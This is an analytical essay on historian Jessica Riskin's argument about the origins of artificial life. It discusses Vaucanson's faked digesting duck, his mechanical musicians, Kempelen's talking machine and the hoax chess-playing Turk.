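# Jessica Riskin's "The Defecating Duck" and the ambiguous origins of artificial life

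## The essay and the question it asks

*The Defecating Duck, Or, The Ambiguous Origins of Artificial Life* (2003) is an essay by the historian of science Jessica Riskin about machines that imitate living things. It appeared in the humanities journal *Critical Inquiry*. Its main subject is a mechanical duck that the French engineer Jacques Vaucanson exhibited in Paris in 1738. The Duck swallowed grain and, after a pause, excreted what looked like droppings, but Vaucanson had faked the digestion. Riskin discusses the Duck alongside two mechanical musicians that Vaucanson built in the same years and later machines that talked, wove patterned cloth or played chess. She argues that Vaucanson's machines began a way of thinking about life and machinery that people still share.

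Riskin earned her doctorate at Berkeley in 1995 and taught at MIT. According to Stanford University's *Jessica Riskin*, she is now the Frances and Charles Field Professor of History there. Her books include *Science in the Age of Sensibility* (2002), *The Restless Clock* (2016), a history of the argument over what makes living things tick, and *The Power of Life* (2026), on the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck.

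The essay grew out of a book Riskin was planning in 2001, with nearly the same title, about attempts from the late seventeenth century to the early twentieth to build machines that simulated life and intelligence. She told the Stanford News Service for its profile *Jessica Riskin* (2001) that she had been most surprised by how much the researchers of her own day had in common with Vaucanson and his successors.

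An automaton is a machine that moves by itself, and in Riskin's essay it usually has the shape of an animal or a person. An android, in the eighteenth-century sense, is a human figure that performs human functions by machinery. Riskin uses "artificial life" to mean any attempt to understand living processes by simulating them with machinery. Artificial Life, capitalized, is the twentieth-century research field that does this mostly with computers.

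Riskin argues that since the 1730s, people working on artificial life have held two contradictory beliefs. They believe that living things are machines, so a skilled enough builder could make one, but also that no machine will capture what is essential to life. In her account, this contradiction sustains the work, because each new machine tests how far mechanical imitation can go.

Her explanation of why the contradiction has lasted runs roughly as follows:

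1. A materialist theory of life is widely held, so people have a reason to think that a machine could do what living things do.
2. The same theory fails to explain consciousness, so people also have a reason to think that any machine would leave something out.

The essay concludes that people will keep trying to build life, and keep expecting to fail, as long as both conditions hold. Both still hold, so we still live in what Riskin calls "the age of Vaucanson".

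This argument is logically loose, because a materialist could say that nobody has explained consciousness *yet* and have no doubts about the machines. But Riskin is making a historical claim about what people have tended to believe, and it requires only that people commonly take unexplained things to be unexplainable. A more awkward problem is that Vaucanson faked digestion, not consciousness. Materialism's failure to explain the mind doesn't explain why an engineer in 1738 would have thought he couldn't build a working gut. That requires a separate explanation of what people of the time thought clockwork could do.

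### Mechanism and materialism

The words "mechanism" and "materialism" often travel together, and the argument depends on keeping them apart.

Mechanism is the view that living things work as machines do, through the arrangement and motion of their parts. It displaced a view that went back to Aristotle, who distinguished living things, which moved themselves at will, from lifeless things, which only followed their natures (earth and water sank, air and fire rose). Riskin (2016), in *Frolicsome Engines*, uses this contrast to explain why siphons appealed to ancient builders such as Hero of Alexandria, who used them to make figures of birds drink and chirp. A siphon carries water upwards, against its nature, and tends to do so in fits and starts, so the water seems to move at will.

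René Descartes argued in the 1640s that the whole world, including living bodies, consists of moving parts, and that one can understand it as a clockmaker understands a clock. A clockmaker explains the motion of the hour hand by the wheel that turns it and the weight that turns the wheel. A mechanist explains a heartbeat or a flinch the same way, by physical causes rather than purposes. Descartes had real machines in mind. He lived for a time at Saint-Germain-en-Laye, where the engineer Tomaso Francini had built grottoes for Henri IV in which running water made Mercury play a trumpet and set blacksmiths and weavers to work. In his *Treatise on Man*, Descartes compared the nerves to the pipes of such fountains and the rational soul to the fountain keeper, who sits by the tanks and directs the water.

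Materialism, the view that life and thought belong to matter and need no separate soul, does away with the fountain keeper. Descartes was therefore a mechanist about the body but not a materialist about the human mind. Julien Offray de La Mettrie, a French physician, was both a mechanist and a materialist, as the title of his *Man a Machine* (1747) indicates. A materialist need not be a mechanist, however. According to *Diving into the mind of pioneering French biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck*, an excerpt from Riskin's latest book published by the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences, Lamarck held that thoughts and sensations must have physical causes, but he also believed that living matter had an upward-striving power of its own and that it was a mistake to reduce animate bodies to inorganic ones.

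The distinction bears on the date of 1738, because people were certainly using lifelike machines to discuss life and consciousness before the Duck. Riskin herself traces the habit to the middle of the seventeenth century in the 2010 version of her essay *Machines in the Garden*, whose opening is quoted in New Savanna's *Mechanical Beings in the Age of Descartes* (2013). A later version, Riskin (2019), treats those machines as a source of Descartes's division between mental self and mechanical body. So if something began in the 1730s, it was narrower than the general habit of using machines to think about life.

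One candidate is the tension itself. A follower of Descartes is sure in advance that the machine will do everything the body does but lack a rational soul, and so has little to learn about its limits by building one. A materialist assumes no such boundary and has to find out by trying. This is a good reason to start the story after Descartes, but not specifically in 1738. La Mettrie's book came nine years after the Duck, and the outcry over it drove him out of the Dutch Republic. The phrase "widely held" describes the materialism of today much better than that of Vaucanson's Paris.

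Riskin's later work also raises some doubt about the materialist half of the argument. She edited the 2007 collection *Genesis Redux*, whose main finding, according to the publisher's summary, is that attempts to make artificial life have rarely come from a wish to reduce life and mind to machinery, and that designers have generally assumed a role for something nonmechanical. That finding fits the expectation of failure very well, but fits less well with the idea that materialism supplied the motive. Describing *The Restless Clock* in *Q&A with Jessica Riskin* (2026), an interview with Deborah Kalb, Riskin spoke of two competing traditions, one that saw living beings as passive machines and one that saw them as active and self-making. This differs from her 2003 claim, which placed the conflict within individual people and is harder to document than a struggle between rival camps.

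### Representation and simulation

The other possibility is that a new kind of machine began in the 1730s. Riskin distinguishes representation, which imitates outward behaviour without trying to copy the process inside, from simulation, which provides a working model for learning about the natural thing.

Most older automata were plainly representations of how a person or animal looked and moved, and did not reproduce its inner workings. In the fifteenth century, pilgrims to Boxley Abbey in Kent saw a mechanical Christ that rolled its eyes and bit its lip, moved by strings of hair. Riskin's main examples are later and more elaborate. In 1644 the engineer Isaac de Caus published a design for a scene in which small birds flutter and sing until an owl turns to face them, then fall silent until it turns away. A water wheel drives the scene, and a pegged cylinder like the one in a music box controls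 the sequence. The scene depicts fear, but nothing in the mechanism corresponds to a bird's throat or nerves. Maillard's mechanical swan of 1733 was also unlike a real swan inside. A paddle wheel moved it through the water while gears swung its head from side to side.

Riskin contrasts these with the three androids that the Jaquet-Droz family, Swiss clockmakers, finished in 1774: a boy who writes, a boy who draws and a lady who plays a keyboard instrument. Their makers modelled the hands on the skeletons of human hands. She argues that they were copying the internal workings that produce a body's movements as well as the movements themselves.

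The example is fair, but it shows simulation in only part of a machine. Jointed fingers modelled on real bones may teach something about how a hand works. The writing boy's message, of up to forty characters, is set by adjustable wheels, which nobody could have mistaken for a model of how a child composes a sentence. The figure therefore simulates a child's hand but only represents the rest of the child. It is safer to ask of each function whether the maker copied the process than to classify whole automata as simulations or representations. The Duck needs that treatment more than any other machine in the essay, because its wings were carefully modelled but its digestion was faked.

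Historians also disagree about what the Jaquet-Droz makers were trying to copy. Gulizia (2016), in a review of Elly Truitt's book *Medieval Robots*, contrasts Riskin, for whom eighteenth-century automata yielded knowledge of anatomy, with Adelheid Voskuhl, for whom the women automata replicated the way a cultivated person sat, moved and showed feeling at the keyboard. A review of Voskuhl's *Androids in the Enlightenment* (2013) reports that she connects the androids with the artisan workshops, polite sociability and sentimental music-making of their own time, and refuses to treat them as signs of the coming industrial age. Both readings can be true of one figure, since a maker might study bones to build the fingers and manners to set the tilt of the head. But on Voskuhl's reading, much of the effort went into copying refined outward behaviour, which is representation by Riskin's definition.

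Riskin admits that "simulation" is an anachronism. In the eighteenth century the word meant fakery, but she uses it in a twentieth-century sense because she thinks the practice existed before the name. This is defensible, and historians often do it, but it means that the makers' own vocabulary cannot serve as evidence that their machines were simulations. The evidence has to come from what they built and from whether they, or people who watched, compared the machine with the animal and drew conclusions about the animal.

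Riskin's wording has also shifted a little. In *Frolicsome Engines*, she still credits Vaucanson with the first simulative automata, but she introduces them as machines that really performed the tasks they appeared to perform, such as playing an actual flute. A machine can really perform a task without performing it the way a body does. When a machine does a human job by a quite different process, Riskin's essay treats it as functional replacement, and her main example is the automatic loom.

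Riskin found one exception to her own chronology. In the 1670s a Württemberg physician named Reyselius reportedly made an artificial man that showed the circulation of the blood, digestion and breathing. If the reports are accurate, it was a simulation in her full sense, sixty years early, and it included digestion, which Vaucanson faked. One isolated case does little to weaken a claim about when the practice caught on, but it counts more against any claim that nobody could have conceived of such a simulation before the 1730s. Gulizia warns of the dangers of trying to establish if, when and how automata passed from representation to simulation. Truitt, in the book Gulizia reviews, places the formative debate about automata in the Middle Ages.

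### The missing century and a half

Riskin published a companion piece, *Eighteenth-Century Wetware*, in 2003, the same year as the Duck essay. "Wetware" is computer slang for the brain and nervous system, and she applies it to a period when makers of automata were trying to make machinery more like flesh and had begun to use leather, papier-mâché and wood.

The companion essay's central distinction is between analogy and simulation. Descartes drew an analogy when he likened nerves to fountain pipes, since he did not propose to build a statue with pipes and study it in place of a man. The builder of a simulation commits to the claim that the machine works as the animal does, and can therefore reason from one to the other. Riskin finds that simulation in this sense flourished from the 1730s to the 1790s and then became rare until the twentieth century.

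This gap in simulation is hard to reconcile with "The Defecating Duck", which says the Duck started a dynamic that has marked artificial life ever since. If the revival began in the 1940s, with Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener's cybernetics, the gap lasted about 150 years, while the periods of simulation before and after it, up to the year Riskin was writing, total about 120. By her own definition, there was very little artificial life for more than half the time the dynamic is supposed to cover.

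The best reply is that the beliefs persisted into the nineteenth century while the projects changed. The German physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz, in his lecture *On the Interaction of Natural Forces* (1854), looked back at Vaucanson's Duck and the Jaquet-Droz figures. He could not believe that such able men would have spent so much time on what his own age regarded as toys unless they had seriously hoped to solve a great problem. He said his contemporaries no longer wanted a machine that could do the thousand services of one man, but one that did a single service in place of a thousand men. Yet in the same lecture he compared the animal body to a steam engine in the way it obtains heat and force. His friend Emil du Bois-Reymond, also a committed mechanist in physiology, argued in *On the Limits of Our Knowledge of Nature* (1872) that no knowledge of matter in motion would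 ever explain consciousness. So both of Riskin's beliefs survived in Berlin and Königsberg as analogy and argument, though hardly anyone was building machines like the Duck.

The reply works, but if people could hold both beliefs for a century and a half without trying to simulate life, then those beliefs alone do not produce artificial life. Something else must be present, perhaps suitable materials, patrons or a paying public, and Riskin leaves it out of the two conditions from which she derives "the age of Vaucanson."

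The belief that living things are machines may also not have stayed the same over time. In his 2016 review of *The Restless Clock* for the *London Review of Books*, Steven Shapin singles out Riskin's attention to what people in the past thought machines *were* as her greatest contribution. She gives an example in *Frolicsome Engines*. Edgar Allan Poe, writing in 1836, assumed that a machine could not respond to what an opponent did. Descartes had assumed the opposite two centuries before, and so did the engineering students to whom Riskin assigned Poe's essay. Calling an animal a machine means something different in each case. In the same piece, she traces a continuous line of devices from the pegged cylinder through the punched cards of the loom to the silicon chip, but warns that the earlier makers had no concept of programming or information and worked from a very different understanding.

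The claim that the Duck inaugurated the present age can therefore be read in two ways. Later builders may have inherited the problem from Vaucanson through some chain of influence, or similar conditions may have produced a similar state of mind twice, with the Duck as the first clear case. Riskin's language in 2003 suggests inheritance, but her argument from the two conditions supports only recurrence. So does her remark to the Stanford News Service that people tend to think of work on artificial life as too cutting-edge to have any history, since researchers who believed this were not knowingly continuing anyone's work.

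## Vaucanson's Duck: what worked and what was faked

Vaucanson, a glove maker's son from Grenoble, learned about machinery as a boy by studying a clock. He watched it through the cracks in a partition while his mother held pious conversations with two ladies in a convent. After months of puzzling, he understood its escapement, the device that lets the wheels advance only one tooth at a time. The marquis de Condorcet told this story in his eulogy of Vaucanson, written for the Académie royale des sciences after Vaucanson died in 1782. He added that the boy furnished a toy chapel with angels that flapped their wings and priests that performed parts of a service.

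Vaucanson was twenty-nine when he showed the Duck in Paris in the winter of 1738. It stood between his two mechanical musicians in a hall of the Hôtel de Longueville, according to Linda Hall Library's *Jacques de Vaucanson* (2023). Visitors paid three livres, about a week's wages for a Parisian worker. Many came anyway, according to Stanford University's profile of Riskin, because the Duck was a stunning piece of clockwork and because they thought it might reflect how life actually worked.

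In Riskin's description, a falling weight drove the Duck by turning a lower cylinder, which turned a larger one above it. As the upper cylinder turned, its cams, or raised shapes, pushed against a frame of about thirty levers. The levers moved different parts of the Duck's skeleton, so the positions of the cams determined what the Duck did and in what order. It could drink, dabble in water with a gurgling noise, stand up, lie down, bend its neck, and move its wings, tail and larger feathers. Once wound up, it went through the whole performance without further help.

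The wings were the most impressive of the parts that weren't faked. Each had more than four hundred jointed pieces, and Vaucanson copied the bones down to their bumps and hollows. He perforated the metal feathers so visitors could look inside.

Nobody can now open the Duck to check any of this, though it seems to have survived until late in the nineteenth century. Linda Hall Library mentions mysterious photographs that may show its remains on top of the driving drum. *Scientific American* printed a drawing of its insides in 1899, but the artist almost certainly did not work from the real Duck. Everything historians know about the digestion therefore comes from Vaucanson's own words and from a few people who later examined the Duck, or a duck that may not have been his.

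### What Vaucanson claimed

Vaucanson described the Duck in a letter to the abbé Desfontaines, a Paris journalist. An English edition, *An account of the mechanism of an automaton*, appeared in 1742, translated by the experimental lecturer J. T. Desaguliers. On its title page, Vaucanson described a duck that macerated its food, or softened the grain by soaking it.

Vaucanson makes bolder claims in the passages of the letter itself that *The Popular Appeal of Automata* reprints. He wrote that he had represented the mechanism of the intestines and exactly imitated all the parts needed for eating, drinking and digesting. By his account, the Duck digested its food "as in real Animals, by Dissolution, not Trituration" (grinding), and pipes then carried the digested matter to the anus, where a sphincter let it out. He even described fitting a small chemical laboratory into the stomach to break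 down the grain.

Vaucanson also hedged his claims, saying he would explain the dissolving "upon another Occasion". He did not claim this was "a perfect Digestion", since it made no blood and no nourishment for the animal, and he hoped nobody would be so unkind as to reproach him for that. He claimed to imitate only three steps of digestion: swallowing the grain, dissolving it, and passing it out visibly changed.

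Vaucanson claimed without reservation that the duck dissolved its food, and this was the step he faked. His hedges did not qualify that claim. His disclaimer about blood and nourishment covered only what a real body does with food after dissolving it. When he promised to explain later how the dissolving worked, he took for granted that it did.

In the letter, Vaucanson also flatly denied any trickery, in a passage Riskin does not quote. He wrote that some ladies might have preferred to see the Duck covered in feathers, but that he had left the whole mechanism exposed so that no one would suspect a "conceal'd or juggling Contrivance" ("juggling" then meant conjuring). He was indeed open about how the wings worked, and this probably made the digestion easier to believe, since a visitor who could see hundreds of working parts had little reason to wonder what was in the containers.

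### Grinding or dissolving

By choosing dissolution, Vaucanson took sides in a dispute that his educated visitors would probably have recognized. Christin and Zanetti (2025), in *De l'estomac*, trace it to Philippe Hecquet, a devout physician whose 1709 treatise opposed people who obtained medical dispensations from the Lenten fast. Hecquet argued from the mechanics of the body that meatless food suited human nature, and as part of that argument he held that the stomach digests by grinding. In later books he denied that ferments played any part. The physicians Nicolas Andry and Raymond Vieussens attacked him in print, and the learned journals carried at least twenty articles on the subject in four years. The dispute reached the Academy of Sciences in 1719.

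Hecquet held that digestion is mechanical, and a clockwork duck could easily have worked that way. A pair of small millstones in its stomach would have ground the grain in full view of the public, with no need for fraud. Vaucanson instead endorsed the chemical theory, according to which levers and cams cannot digest food.

If Vaucanson sincerely believed that digestion was chemical, he had a good reason to think that clockwork would not reproduce it. This may explain why he despaired of building a gut, whereas the mystery of consciousness does not. A materialist who rejected souls could accept this reason, since chemical reactions are as material as gears.

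Real ducks both dissolve and grind their food. Glands in the first part of the stomach secrete digestive juices, and a muscular gizzard then grinds the food. The naturalist René-Antoine Ferchault de Réaumur established much of this for birds in 1752. He found that the gizzards of grain-eating birds could flatten metal tubes, while a bird of prey dissolved meat that he had enclosed in a tube to protect it from grinding. Vaucanson was right that animals dissolve their food, but he was wrong to rule out grinding in a duck.

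### Who exposed the Duck

People grew suspicious because the promised explanation never came. In 1755 a critic claimed that the Duck was nothing more than a coffee grinder. The critic still assumed that the grain went in at one end and came out at the other. On this view, Vaucanson had built a stomach that ground food, as Hecquet believed real stomachs did, while claiming that it dissolved food.

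Many readers went on believing Vaucanson. The entry *Automaton* in the 1778 edition of Encyclopaedia Britannica still described the Duck as digesting food by dissolving it rather than grinding it. The entry also repeated one of Vaucanson's qualifications, that what came out was not real excrement but food "considerably altered" from its original state.

In a 1783 travel book, the Berlin writer and publisher Friedrich Nicolai reported the decisive observation. Someone who had watched the swallowing mechanism closely saw that the grain stopped at the base of the mouth tube and never reached the stomach. The observer reasoned that dissolving grain would take much longer than the short pause between the Duck's meal and its droppings, so the droppings could not have come from the meal. Someone must have loaded the rear of the Duck with imitation excrement before each performance.

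The stopped grain is direct and sufficient evidence that the Duck did not digest its food. The loading at the rear was inferred, though it is hard to think of another explanation for the droppings.

The popular version of the story leaves all this out. *February 11, 1738* (2018), a short history in the American Physical Society's APS News, credits the discovery to the French magician Jean-Eugène Robert-Houdin alone. Robert-Houdin claimed it himself in memoirs from the late 1850s. He wrote that the Duck came to Paris in 1844 with a damaged wing, and that while repairing it he found the trick, a pump that pushed out breadcrumbs dyed green. But Nicolai's book had been in print for six decades by 1844.

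It is also doubtful that Robert-Houdin handled the original. Vaucanson had sold his automata long before, and they had passed through several owners. When Goethe saw the Duck in a private collection in 1805, it had lost its feathers and still ate oats but could no longer digest them. A duck fit to exhibit in 1844 must at least have been heavily repaired. The two descriptions also differ: Nicolai reported that the grain stayed near the throat, while Robert-Houdin described it falling into a box under the belly. Many modern accounts combine the two and state as fact that Vaucanson's Duck used the green breadcrumbs. The Duck's digestion was almost certainly faked, but the evidence for the breadcrumbs is Robert-Houdin's account of a machine that may not have been Vaucanson's.

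### Whether the fake marks a limit

Riskin bases her interpretation on the unevenness of Vaucanson's work. He copied the wings bone by bone but loaded the rear end with ready-made droppings. A showman would hardly have bothered with the bones, and a committed mechanist would at least have tried to build the gut. She concludes that he was sorting an animal's functions into those machinery could reproduce and those it could not, and that he judged digestion to be in the second group. As the Stanford University profile describes it, clockwork would do for muscles and bones but not for anything as complex and messy as intestines. On this reading, the Duck embodied both sides of the contradiction she finds in artificial life.

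Riskin's reading differs from those of Gaby Wood, in the popular history *Edison's Eve* (2002), and Daniel Cottom, in the essay *The Work of Art in the Age of Mechanical Digestion* (1999). Both, as she reads them, take the Duck as an expression of unbridled mechanism, the idea that if clockwork can digest, nothing in the body is beyond it. As evidence that people at the time did see a limit, she cites Condorcet, who allowed in his eulogy of Vaucanson that nature might digest by means "of another kind than those he could imitate".

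The full sentence in the Académie royale des sciences volume supports Riskin's argument less than the part she quotes. In it, Condorcet offers two possible excuses for Vaucanson. Nature may have used means that he could not imitate, or the physicians may have guessed wrong about how digestion works. The second excuse has nothing to do with the limits of machinery, because it means that Vaucanson faithfully built what the physicians' bad theory described.

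Condorcet also wrote that the grain underwent "a sort of trituration" in the stomach before passing into the intestines. This grinding matches the coffee grinder of 1755 and is exactly what Vaucanson had denied. Condorcet mentioned two ducks, where Vaucanson's letter describes one. He was evidently relying on memory or hearsay, and nothing he wrote suggests that he knew about the fraud. He reported that the Academy had examined the Flute-player and confirmed that it really played, but mentioned no such examination of the Duck. The eulogy therefore shows that a leading French intellectual of the 1780s could imagine digestion being something a mechanic could not reproduce, but it is not evidence that he, or anyone in 1738, learned this from the fake.

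It is hard to see how the Duck could have taught visitors the limits of machinery, because Vaucanson hid from them that the digestion was faked. If they believed their eyes, they saw a machine that digested, and the natural conclusion was that machinery could reproduce more of the body's functions than anyone had thought.

Vaucanson's hedges could be used to defend Riskin, but they misled readers about how much the machinery could do. He told the public that the imitation was partial, and the Britannica entry shows that some of this reached readers forty years later. But the shortfall they heard about was in making blood and nourishment. A reader who trusted every word of the letter would have thought that machinery could imitate a living animal well beyond the point where Vaucanson actually gave up.

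The early suspicion makes a better defence. The critic of 1755 seems to have thought that clockwork could grind but not digest, and the observer in Nicolai's book used what he knew about real digestion to catch the machine out. People like these did ask what machinery could and could not do, because they doubted the Duck. But they wrote seventeen and forty-five years after the exhibition. If the Duck taught its public about a limit, it did so mainly through its exposure in the 1780s.

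For the paying public of 1738, then, Wood and Cottom's reading looks closer to the truth. Riskin's works better for Vaucanson, since he knew what was in the containers. But the fake shows only what he could not or would not build at the time. He had to fit the mechanism inside a duck-sized body and show it to customers who would not wait hours for it to digest. Under those constraints, even an engineer who expected machines to manage digestion within fifty years would have faked it.

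Vaucanson's later plans suggest he did not regard the inside of the body as off limits. Condorcet reported that he long worked in secret on an automaton that would contain the whole mechanism of the circulation of the blood. The vessels were to be made of "elastic gum", or rubber, which workers had to shape in the country that produced it, so a skilled anatomist would go to Guiana to supervise them. Louis XV approved and even ordered the voyage, but officials moved so slowly that Vaucanson gave up in disgust. After his early trials he had been almost ready to vouch for some success, and Condorcet remarked that he was not a man to make promises lightly. That remark seems odd given Vaucanson's letter to Desfontaines.

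The heart is a pump, and so a machine, and Vaucanson seriously intended to build a heart and arteries. He faked the stomach, which he believed worked by dissolving food. He may well have been distinguishing mechanical processes from chemical ones, rather than machines from living things. Riskin is right that he made a judgement about the limits of clockwork, but it was more modest than the one she attributes to the age he began.

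### A machine that does digest

The Belgian artist Wim Delvoye later built the digesting machine that Vaucanson had advertised. His *Cloaca* takes in meals and passes them through a row of glass vessels, where enzymes and bacteria break them down at body temperature. After about a day it produces something very like human faeces. APS News dates it to 2006, but Riskin cites a catalogue from 2000, the year Delvoye first showed the machine in Antwerp. It succeeds where the Duck failed because Delvoye used digestive enzymes and living bacteria as well as moving parts, though this means the machine arguably does not do all of the digesting itself.

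Hardly anyone has raised that objection, which rather supports Riskin's view that *Cloaca* no longer poses the philosophical question the Duck did. She thinks this is because people no longer look to digestion for the difference between a living thing and a machine. Delvoye presented *Cloaca* as art and sold the feces it produced to collectors in sealed bags.

Digestion, however, lost its philosophical importance well before *Cloaca*, as chemists and physiologists had explained it in the nineteenth century. This fits Riskin's claim that people now expect machines to fail because nobody has explained consciousness. It also means that people's idea of what is essential to life can change without anyone building anything, so by the time a machine does what its predecessors could not, people may no longer consider that ability essential.

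## The mechanical musicians, the talking machine and the chess player

The Flute-player, an android that shared a hall with the Duck, played a real flute without trickery, blowing into it and covering the holes with its fingers. Some early visitors refused to believe this and supposed that a small organ inside the figure made the music. Vaucanson could answer them because he had explained the whole mechanism. According to Linda Hall Library, the entire Academy of Sciences came to see the Flute-player in 1738, before the Duck joined it, and Vaucanson wrote the members an account of how it worked, which he then published. He promised to explain the Duck's digestion too, but never did.

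### What Vaucanson learned from the musicians

Falling weights drove two sets of gears in the Flute-player's pedestal. The lower set pumped nine bellows, whose three groups carried different loads and so supplied air at three pressures. Pipes carried the air up through the chest to a single windpipe and a hollow mouth. The upper set turned a cylinder whose raised bars pushed on fifteen levers, and wires and chains ran from the levers to the parts of the body. Seven levers worked the fingers, and three let in air at the different pressures. Four moved the lips, which could open, close, and shift forward or back. The last moved a metal tongue that interrupted the air between notes.

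Vaucanson took the timing of the tunes from a human player. As Riskin describes it, a flautist played while someone else beat time with a sharp stylus on the turning cylinder, marking where each measure fell.

His memoir to the Academy also set out a theory of the flute. Vaucanson held that pitch depends on how fast the air vibrates, which in turn depends on how hard the player blows, the size and shape of the opening the air passes through, and the sounding length of the tube, which the fingers change by covering and uncovering holes. On many notes a flautist can keep the same fingering and jump an octave by blowing harder through narrower lips. Human players adjust all of this by habit and can't say how much each adjustment contributes. Vaucanson's levers controlled pressure, lips and fingers separately, which is why Riskin regards the Flute-player as an experiment in acoustics.

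The experiment worked, and the figure played about a dozen tunes. This is good evidence that Vaucanson had found the right things to control, but weaker evidence for his account of why they matter. He could keep adjusting the machine by ear until it sounded right, even if his theory of vibration was mistaken.

The Academy's certificate praised Vaucanson for imitating everything a human player has to do, including the work of the fingers, lips and tongue and the changes in wind. This supports Riskin's use of the word "simulation", because the academicians were comparing the process inside the machine with the process in a man. The article on androids in Diderot and d'Alembert's *Encyclopédie* gave the Flute-player as its modern example. But it defined an android more loosely, as a figure whose functions *outwardly* resemble a man's, which in Riskin's terms is representation rather than simulation.

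Vaucanson's second musician played a pipe with one hand and beat a small drum, the tabor, with the other. The pipe had only three holes, so most of its notes depended on how hard the player blew. In the machine, the pressure ranged from one ounce for the lowest note to fifty-six pounds for the highest.

Vaucanson found that the right pressure for a note depended partly on the note before it, although he had first assumed that each note needed one finger position and one pressure. A D, for example, needed more pressure after an E than after a C. In the end he had to use twice as many pressures as notes. Riskin adds that human pipers made this correction without knowing it, and that nobody explained the physics of overtones behind it until Helmholtz in the 1860s.

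Vaucanson's mechanical piper fits Riskin's definition of simulation better than any other machine in her essay. Because his first plan for the machine failed, Vaucanson learned something about human pipers that they couldn't have told him.

The discovery also shows how far the process could be divided into parts. If pressure depended on the note alone, a pipe with ten notes would need ten pressures. If every pair of successive notes needed its own, the same pipe would need ninety. Vaucanson's rule gives twenty. He could not build each note in isolation, but with ten more settings he could still build the tune from parts.

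### Kempelen's talking machine

Speech seemed harder to mechanize than music. Desfontaines, the journalist to whom Vaucanson addressed his letter about the Duck, predicted in 1738 that nobody would build a talking machine, because nobody could find out exactly what the larynx, tongue and lips did during speech. La Mettrie drew the opposite conclusion from the same exhibition, writing in *Man a Machine* that after the Flute-player and the Duck he no longer considered a talking machine impossible.

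Wolfgang von Kempelen, a Hungarian official who served the Habsburg court, worked on a talking machine for about twenty years and described it in a 1791 book. The machine had bellows for lungs, an ivory reed for the glottis, a flexible mouth and two small tubes for nostrils. Kempelen played it like an instrument, so it was not an automaton. He pressed the bellows with his forearm, shaped the vowels by moving his hand over its mouth, and worked levers for sounds such as *sh* and *r*. The machine could say words and short phrases in a childish voice.

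Kempelen first tried to produce each sound separately, with its own reed and key, as in an organ. The machine made the sounds, but they could not be joined into words. He concluded that speech sounds become distinct only in relation to one another, when a speaker links them in words and phrases. So he rebuilt the machine with one glottis and one mouth that changed shape from sound to sound, as a person's does. He also noticed that listeners relied on context to understand the machine.

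This goes somewhat further than Vaucanson's result. He found that the mechanical piper had to play a D differently depending on the note before it. In speech, the neighbouring sounds also affected whether a listener could recognize a sound at all. Some of what makes speech intelligible therefore lies outside the speaker's throat, and a better artificial mouth could not have supplied it.

Both men had assumed that they could divide a performance into its smallest units, build each one and then string them together. The assumption failed, and both got further by keeping the machinery and dividing the process differently. The episodes are evidence against one way of dividing a process, but not against mechanism, and they don't settle whether a living body is a machine. They do show that a maker could learn something definite from a failed imitation, which is the part of Riskin's argument that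 the Duck supports least.

### The Turk

Kempelen's most famous machine was a fraud. In 1769 he built a life-size figure in Turkish dress, seated behind a cabinet with a chessboard on top. It beat most of the people who played it because a strong human player sat inside the cabinet.

Before each game the exhibitor opened the doors one after another and held a candle behind the machinery, as if to prove that the cabinet held nothing else. Edgar Allan Poe saw the show several times in America, where the showman Johann Maelzel had taken it after Kempelen's death. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), Poe worked out how a man inside could escape notice. When the man heard the key in the back door of the small cupboard, he leaned forward into the main compartment. After the exhibitor had looked through the cupboard and locked it again, the man leaned back behind the clockwork. When the exhibitor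 pulled out the front drawer, the man's legs dropped into the space behind it.

Others had guessed at a hidden player before Poe. Riskin reproduces an engraving from a 1789 pamphlet in which Joseph Racknitz tried to reveal the secret. Poe wrongly thought the man rose into the Turk's body and watched the board from there. The real players stayed in the cabinet and followed the game from below, using magnets in the chessmen.

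Kempelen was fairly relaxed about the deception. He never gave away the secret, but Poe quotes him calling the Turk "a bagatelle", or trifle, which seemed marvellous only because of the boldness of the idea and a lucky choice of methods for "promoting the illusion". His friend Karl Gottlieb von Windisch, who published admiring letters about the Turk in 1783, acknowledged that it was a deception, but one that did honour to human nature. Vaucanson, by contrast, had assured his readers in print that the Duck contained no conjuring, although he too was hiding something.

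### Poe's argument

Poe did not think he needed to look inside the cabinet. He believed he could prove in advance that no machine could play chess.

Poe based his proof on a contrast between the Turk and the calculating engine of the English mathematician Charles Babbage. In arithmetic, he argued, the data fix the first step, the first step fixes the second, and so on to the answer. Because the process is "finite and determinate", one can imagine wheels that carry it out. In chess, no move necessarily follows from the one before, because the opponent may reply in different ways, and the uncertainty grows as the game goes on. Poe concluded that only a mind could be directing the Turk.

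He was right that a person was directing it, but his argument doesn't show this. Nobody can deduce a whole game from its first move, but a chess-playing machine doesn't have to. It needs only a rule that gives it a legal move in any position it faces. That rule can be determinate even though the opponent's choices make the game unpredictable. Babbage himself later wrote that an automaton could play any game of skill. In 1912, 85 years before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that used a king and rook to force checkmate against a human player's lone king.

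Poe's essay, published in the Southern Literary Messenger, also included a numbered list of observations, some of which are much better. The Turk's left shoulder always moved slightly about two seconds before its arm did. If the opponent took back his piece in that interval, the arm stayed still, even though Maelzel had his back turned and had done nothing. Something inside the Turk was evidently keeping track of the opponent's board. Poe also noticed that the figure rolled its eyes and shook its head only when its next move was obvious. A designer would have saved these signs of thought for difficult positions, when a hidden man would have been too busy to produce them.

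Another item on the list is wrong. The Turk sometimes lost, and Poe argued that a pure machine would always win, because a principle that let it play one game could be extended to let it win them all. That cannot be true of every such machine, because two of them could not both win when they played each other. Playing legally, playing well and playing perfectly are also very different achievements, as decades of losing chess programs later showed.

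Poe trusted his proof from first principles more than his observations, though the observations were better evidence. In a footnote he apologized for including several of them, since he thought the proof had settled the matter. He included them for friends who would find them more persuasive.

### Mechanics as conjurers

Riskin uses the Turk and the Duck to argue that mechanics turned to conjuring when they wanted to show a machine performing a task that people believed no machine could do.

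Kempelen built a working model of the vocal tract, which is a kind of wind instrument. For his chess player, he hid a man inside the machine, at a time (1769) when nobody knew how to mechanize the game.

But Desfontaines had thought speech was beyond machines too, and Kempelen responded with two decades of experiments. The public also disagreed about whether a machine could play chess. Poe complained that men of "great general acuteness" pronounced the Turk a pure machine without hesitation. The Turk was a conjuring trick from the start, not a fallback after Kempelen had failed at mechanics. He built it after watching a French conjurer perform with magnets for the Empress Maria Theresa and promising her something better.

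As with the Duck, a simpler explanation is that the maker faked what he did not yet know how to build. The eighteenth-century evidence does not easily distinguish this explanation from Riskin's, because nobody recorded what Vaucanson or Kempelen privately expected of future machines.

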